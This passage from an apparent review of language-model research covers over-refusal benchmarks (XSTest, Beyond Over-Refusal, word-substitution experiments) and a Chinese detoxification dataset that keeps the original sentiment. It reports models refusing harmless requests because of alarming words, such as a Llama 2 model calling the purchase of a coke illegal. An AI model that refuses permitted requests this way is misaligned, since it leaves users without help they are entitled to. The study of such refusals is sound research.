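Neither team used preference pairs, and both worked with models that predate chat assistants. Their results apply to DPO only if the preference labels have the same bias, for example because annotators or a classifier consistently rejected responses written in a dialect.

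### Refusals triggered by alarming words

A chat model can also avoid toxicity by refusing to answer, but this is a problem when a harmless request merely contains an alarming word. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such requests and 200 unsafe ones that closely resemble them. For example, "kill" is harmless in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) but not in one about how to kill a person.

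The test needs both safe and unsafe requests because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything or refusing everything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on questions about biological research, likewise argues that a refusal rate alone ranks models incorrectly, and includes 15 requests that a model should refuse.

The largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of XSTest's safe requests outright and another 21.6% in part. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% in part. When asked where to buy a can of coke, the Llama 2 model said the request was for something illegal. Röttger and colleagues blame such refusals on "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model is too sensitive to particular words.

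That explanation doesn't fit every refusal. GPT-4 mostly refused questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. These questions contain no toxic terms, and the model may have refused them because of the kind of information requested.

More recent models vary widely. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 340 safe and 240 unsafe requests, marked the words likely to cause a refusal, and classified the responses by hand. The figures for safe requests include partial refusals.

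| Model | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 5.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 27.4% or 57.2% | 90.9% |

The paper's table and text give different figures for Qwen2-VL. The results for individual types of request average about 26%, which supports the lower figure. The model that refused the most safe requests also refused the most unsafe ones, so the models differ partly in how cautious they are overall.

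*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used the original XSTest to evaluate a model trained to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests. The model made both kinds of error, refusing 9.2% of the safe requests and only 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

Yuan and colleagues also tested conversations of 20 requests within a harmless scenario, such as a game or an ethics course. Refusals were much more common, averaging about 70% for Qwen2-VL. But many of these requests would be unsafe outside the scenario, and the researchers provided the scenario only with the first request. For later requests, the model received only the new request and up to four of its own recent responses. Some refusals may therefore have been reasonable given its input.

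To show that a word caused a refusal, researchers have to change the word without changing what is being requested. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this with eight models of up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that each model tended to refuse and replaced one word with a synonym that has no association with harm. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the drop didn't come merely from choosing requests with high refusal rates.

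Evidence of this kind, from two versions that differ by one word but have the same meaning, is missing for human annotators. It probably overstates the effect of a typical alarming word, since the researchers used a procedure to find a word that was likely to cause the refusal. Where the effect was only 3 points, most refusals must have had other causes. These may include other words in the request, since all eight models received the same rewritten texts.

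Zhang and colleagues also added single words to 20 harmless requests that one of the models almost never refused. The ten words with the strongest predicted effect, from a list of mostly sexual terms and slurs, raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In nearly all of its refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so some of the increase may reflect how it interpreted a strange request.

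Ordinary wording can trigger refusals, as alarming words can. Safety training typically pairs harmful requests with refusals, and a model can learn to associate the harmless parts of those requests with refusing. In a request for step-by-step instructions for making a weapon, for example, the harmless part is "step-by-step instructions". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes much unnecessary refusal to such harmless wording. It reports that, in a model's internal representations, the harmless requests the model rejected were closer to this wording than the ones it accepted.

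Yuan and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore the word that triggers a refusal, rephrasing the request, and reducing the model's attention to the word. These measures made four Llama models answer more of the safe requests, but the researchers warn that they can also weaken protection against unsafe ones. For example, an instruction to ignore "kill" helps a model answer a question about killing a Python process, but it also removes the main sign of danger from a question about killing a person.

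### Removing toxicity without changing the sentiment

A model that neither refuses to respond nor repeats an insult may still rewrite an angry message as a polite one. If a customer writes that a delivery service is trash and its staff are idiots, a system that handles replies could turn the message into a polite question, and the company might not realise how angry the customer is.

*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToxiRewriteCN, a dataset for testing whether models can remove toxicity from a text without changing its emotional tone. It contains 1,556 toxic Chinese texts, each with its toxic words marked and a non-toxic version that keeps the tone. Qwen-Max, a commercial language model, drafted the rewrites, and three annotators corrected about two-thirds of the ones they kept. The dataset excludes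 hate speech and attacks on identity because removing their toxicity would also remove their message.

The researchers asked 17 models to rewrite the texts. They counted the marked words that disappeared and used one classifier to detect remaining toxicity. A second classifier sorted the rewrites into toxic, neutral and polite. A neutral rewrite keeps the original feeling without the toxicity.

| Model | Marked toxic words removed | Judged non-toxic | Neutral | Polite |
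|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.3% | 80.9% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 88.2% | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.6% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.4% | 74.1% | 43.4% | 21.5% |

Gemini removed almost every marked word, but the first classifier still labeled about a fifth of its rewrites toxic. GPT-4o had the highest share of neutral rewrites of any model, but a third of its rewrites were either toxic or too polite. Results were worse for conversations with several turns, where even GPT-4o's share of non-toxic rewrites was below 56%. The dataset has only about 34 of these conversations, so that figure is imprecise.

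The classifiers are a weak point. Both are versions of Qwen3-32B that the researchers trained on texts from ToxiRewriteCN, so they may give better scores to rewrites that resemble the dataset's own. Their results also differ. The first classifier labelled 19% of Gemini's rewrites toxic, and the second labelled 31%. Gemini tends to keep strong emotion, which the classifiers may have sometimes mislabelled as toxicity.

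Wang and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare a neutral and a polite rewrite of the same text in 100 cases, and people chose the neutral one 79 times. This is unusually direct evidence that readers can prefer a response with more negative sentiment. But the researchers asked them to choose the version that better preserved the writer's intent while removing the toxicity, and a polite rewrite of an angry message can hardly preserve its intent. Annotators asked only to pick the better response might have chosen the polite version more often.
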